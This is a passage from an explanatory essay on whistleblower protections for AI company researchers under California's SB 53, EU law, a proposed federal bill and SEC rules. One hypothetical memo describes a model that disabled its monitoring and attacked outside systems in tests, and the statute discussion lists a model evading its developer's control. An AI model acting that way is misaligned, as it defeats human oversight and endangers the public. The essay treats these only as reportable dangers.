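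Competition also weakens the staff's bargaining position. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, and executives can also point to Chinese developers. If rivals agreed to slow down together, they could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Two people told *The New York Times* that the companies feared this. Amodei's second step therefore depends partly on help from an administration that has rejected that step's aim.

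Most employees also have much less leverage than the elite researchers in these accounts. About 90 percent of Anthropic's staff, and a larger share at the other companies, had not signed the July petition when signatures were counted. A company can replace an ordinary engineer more easily than a chief scientist, and AI may make replacement easier still. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, although researchers there still used it mainly as an assistant. If models begin to do most of the research themselves, as the petition's signers expect soon, threatening to resign will give employees less leverage.

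## What protects an AI researcher who dissents?

An AI researcher at a private company has less legal protection for her opinions than a scientist at the EPA, because the First Amendment does not bind private employers. Employment in almost every American state is also "at will", so either side can end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Her protection therefore depends on whether an exception to at-will employment applies.

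Most researchers have also signed confidentiality agreements. These typically cover model designs, test results and plans, the facts a dissenter would need to convince outsiders. A company can dismiss her for breaking the agreement and may sue her.

Some general laws offer limited help. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it excludes supervisors and often won't cover disputes about how to design a model. California forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which may help a researcher who campaigns for regulation.

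Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report that an employer has broken the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that these laws did little for the people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature wrote *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, for this problem. The law came into force on 1 January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

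The strongest protection is for a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model. Most safety researchers probably qualify, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have. The definition does not mention contractors, outside evaluators or former staff. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted.

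To be protected, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe her information shows either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the part of SB 53 that regulates AI safety. She is still protected if her belief was reasonable but mistaken.

A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

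- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so a researcher who objected to a lawful military use of her company's model would struggle to rely on the law's danger provision.

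Under SB 53, the employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A company cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop her. But the list does not include journalists or evaluators such as METR, so the law may not protect the same memorandum if she sends it to them instead.

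### The anonymous channel and the remedies

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees a way to report these dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. The law does not require the company to agree with the employee or offer her an appeal.

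Anonymity can make retaliation harder to prove. An employer cannot punish someone for writing a report without knowing that she wrote it, so an anonymous author who loses her job must first show that her managers knew she was the author.

A researcher who sues must show that her protected report more likely than not contributed to the penalty, which is the ordinary civil standard. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. This matters because the company holds most of the evidence about motive. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees in deciding whether to issue one. If she wins, the company may have to pay her legal fees.

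The Attorney General can also seek up to $1 million for each violation of some of the safety rules, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The clause that sets this penalty does not cover retaliation.

*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits SB 53 with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports every year, which should provide better evidence of how the law works.

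### One memorandum in three versions

Suppose a researcher works for a large frontier developer in California. The company plans to adopt a design that lets its next model write down less of its reasoning. She objects in a memo to her director, and the company fires her a month later. Her chances of legal protection depend on what she wrote and on whether her job makes her a covered employee.

| What she wrote | Covered employee | Any other employee |
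|---|---|---|
| "This design is unwise. We should choose one that is easier to monitor." | Probably no protection | Probably no protection |
| "In tests, this model disabled its monitoring and attacked outside systems. If we connect it to the internet next month, it could cause billions of dollars of damage." | Probably protected | Doubtful |
| "Our published framework requires a safety review before we use a model widely inside the company. We skipped it." | Probably protected | Probably protected |

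In the first version, she gives a professional judgement about a lawful choice. She may be right that the design will make later models more dangerous, but she has not identified a specific danger or a broken rule. The company can dismiss her for the memorandum and admit it.

The second version describes what the model did, what the company is about to do and how large the damage could be. This is much closer to the danger that SB 53 defines, and the test results give her reasonable grounds to believe it. A memorandum warning only that reduced monitoring "could end badly" would probably fail because the danger is too general. The threshold is also high, so an AI accident that killed seven people, as the Challenger disaster did, would not count unless it also threatened many more people or very expensive property.

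The third version works because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which turns a company's promise into a legal duty. The statute also preserves other employees' right to report violations under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, so she would probably have protection even without a safety role.

Her protection in the third version depends on how much the company has promised. If its framework says only that managers will consider a review, they may not have broken it by skipping one. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the justification for it within 30 days. Anthropic dropped a commitment to act alone from its policy in February 2026. An employee who complained in March that the company had stopped keeping it would have been disagreeing with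 a policy change, not reporting a breach.

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 could face some of these difficulties. Their proposal on monitorability is closest to the first version because it asked companies to make a joint commitment. The dispute also concerns their contact with METR and Ryan Greenblatt, who are not listed recipients. They would have a stronger claim if they had also told a manager about a specific danger or violation and could show that this contributed to their dismissal.

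Lawmakers have a reason not to protect plain disagreement. Researchers constantly argue about designs, and if the law protected every objection, courts would have to examine the motives behind many ordinary personnel decisions. But excluding disagreement leaves people unprotected when they object early, before a danger is specific enough to report. It also gives dissenters an incentive to describe a questionable decision as a catastrophe or a violation, which could make their memos less accurate.

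### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York and Illinois also have frontier safety laws. Separately, both states have general whistleblower statutes that cover reports of illegality or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but not plain disagreement. Neither statute limits this protection to safety staff, so an ordinary engineer who sent her supervisor the second version of the memorandum could be better protected in New York than in California.

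The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. The EU's AI Act extended the directive to breaches of that act, effective 2 August 2026. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. It also covers reports of conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it.

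Under the directive, companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A whistleblower may go public if earlier reports brought no appropriate action or if the public interest is in imminent danger. Courts presume that a penalty was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee could report that her company had skipped such an assessment.

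EU countries apply the directive through their national laws, and a researcher employed in California probably could not rely on it. Nor could most staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, who depend on British law.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, with Republican and Democratic cosponsors. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would cover reports of breaches of federal AI law, security failures that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, whistleblowers would need to act in good faith but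 would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law.

The bill would therefore probably protect the second version of the memorandum, whatever the author's job. It might not protect the third, because the duty to follow a published framework comes from California law. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) identify gaps in the bill's coverage, including reports about state AI law and people contracted to test frontier models, who may be among the first outsiders to see a dangerous result. The researchers still judge that the bill meets most of the requirements for a strong law.

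The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November and is not known to have become law by December. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what form the party's AI legislation would take.

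Another federal proposal could remove some existing protection. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who cosponsors the whistleblower bill, also wants a three-year override of state laws on how companies build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Obernolte's package would create federal duties to publish risk plans and report incidents. But if it cancelled California's duty to follow a published framework without protecting people who reported breaches of the federal duties, the third version of the memorandum would lose much of its legal basis.

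### Reporting to the securities regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, already limits confidentiality agreements. Its Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to hinder people from reporting possible violations of securities law to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one, the energy company Monolith Resources, over exit agreements that made departing staff give up any reward for reporting to the agency.

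The rule covers possible securities violations, not AI risk as such. If a company told investors that it tested every model before release, the rule could help a researcher who knew it had skipped the tests. She could take her evidence to the SEC but not, under this rule, to a newspaper. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so its employees can also use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects staff of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor or a federal agency.

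### What the companies promise

Some companies had their own procedures before SB 53. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has let any employee report a suspected breach under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to investigate such reports and correct any breach it confirms. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation and a way to take reports to the board. Google DeepMind's staff are covered by the Alphabet code of conduct, which invites reports of suspected misconduct and forbids retaliation. Alphabet is Google's parent company.

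The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing a policy lets outsiders check whether it limits who can report or what they can report.

These promises mostly concern breaches, so a researcher who thinks a design is unwise has to rely on ordinary debate. After the October dismissals, OpenAI called its internal debates "often spirited and highly critical" in a statement published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. That may be accurate, but a researcher who is invited to debate is not entitled to a written answer, as a dissenter is under the NRC's procedures.

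### The employers' case for limits

AI companies have good reasons to control what employees disclose. A new model design can be worth a great deal to a rival, and an employee who sends it to outsiders can harm the company even if her safety concern is correct. OpenAI also says that it depends on "a high degree of trust" and forgives mistakes made in good faith. If managers expect colleagues to pass on private discussions, they may stop including safety researchers in them, and the company would then be less likely to hear an objection in time.

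Security is a further concern because foreign governments want to steal AI models. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), a Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would require large Pentagon AI suppliers to report on their protections against insider threats and to report suspected thefts and unauthorised access. They would also have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about acute national security risks. A company under such a deadline may treat an employee's unexplained transfer of files as espionage before finding out whether the employee was consulting a safety evaluator.

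These arguments are much stronger against public disclosure than against confidential reports to the government. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets before passing a report on. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also shields people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. None of the arguments justifies punishing an employee for a memorandum that stays inside the company.

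### Proposed reforms

Gitau and colleagues propose amending the federal bill's provisions on who is protected, what they can report and to whom, and on penalties and remedies. Extending protection to evaluators would close a gap, since a company could otherwise end an evaluator's contract after an unwelcome finding. Companies would also find it harder to justify secrecy if employees could speak to evaluators who were bound to protect trade secrets. California took a step towards this in September 2026 by creating systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Legislators could add certified evaluators to SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures.

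That would still not help the person who wrote the first memorandum. A modest remedy would forbid penalties for internal technical disagreement and require a written answer within a fixed time, while leaving the decision with the company. Employers could reasonably argue that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work might file an objection first to protect herself. Legislators could reduce that risk by keeping the ordinary standard of proof for these cases, instead of making the company meet the higher one in SB 53.
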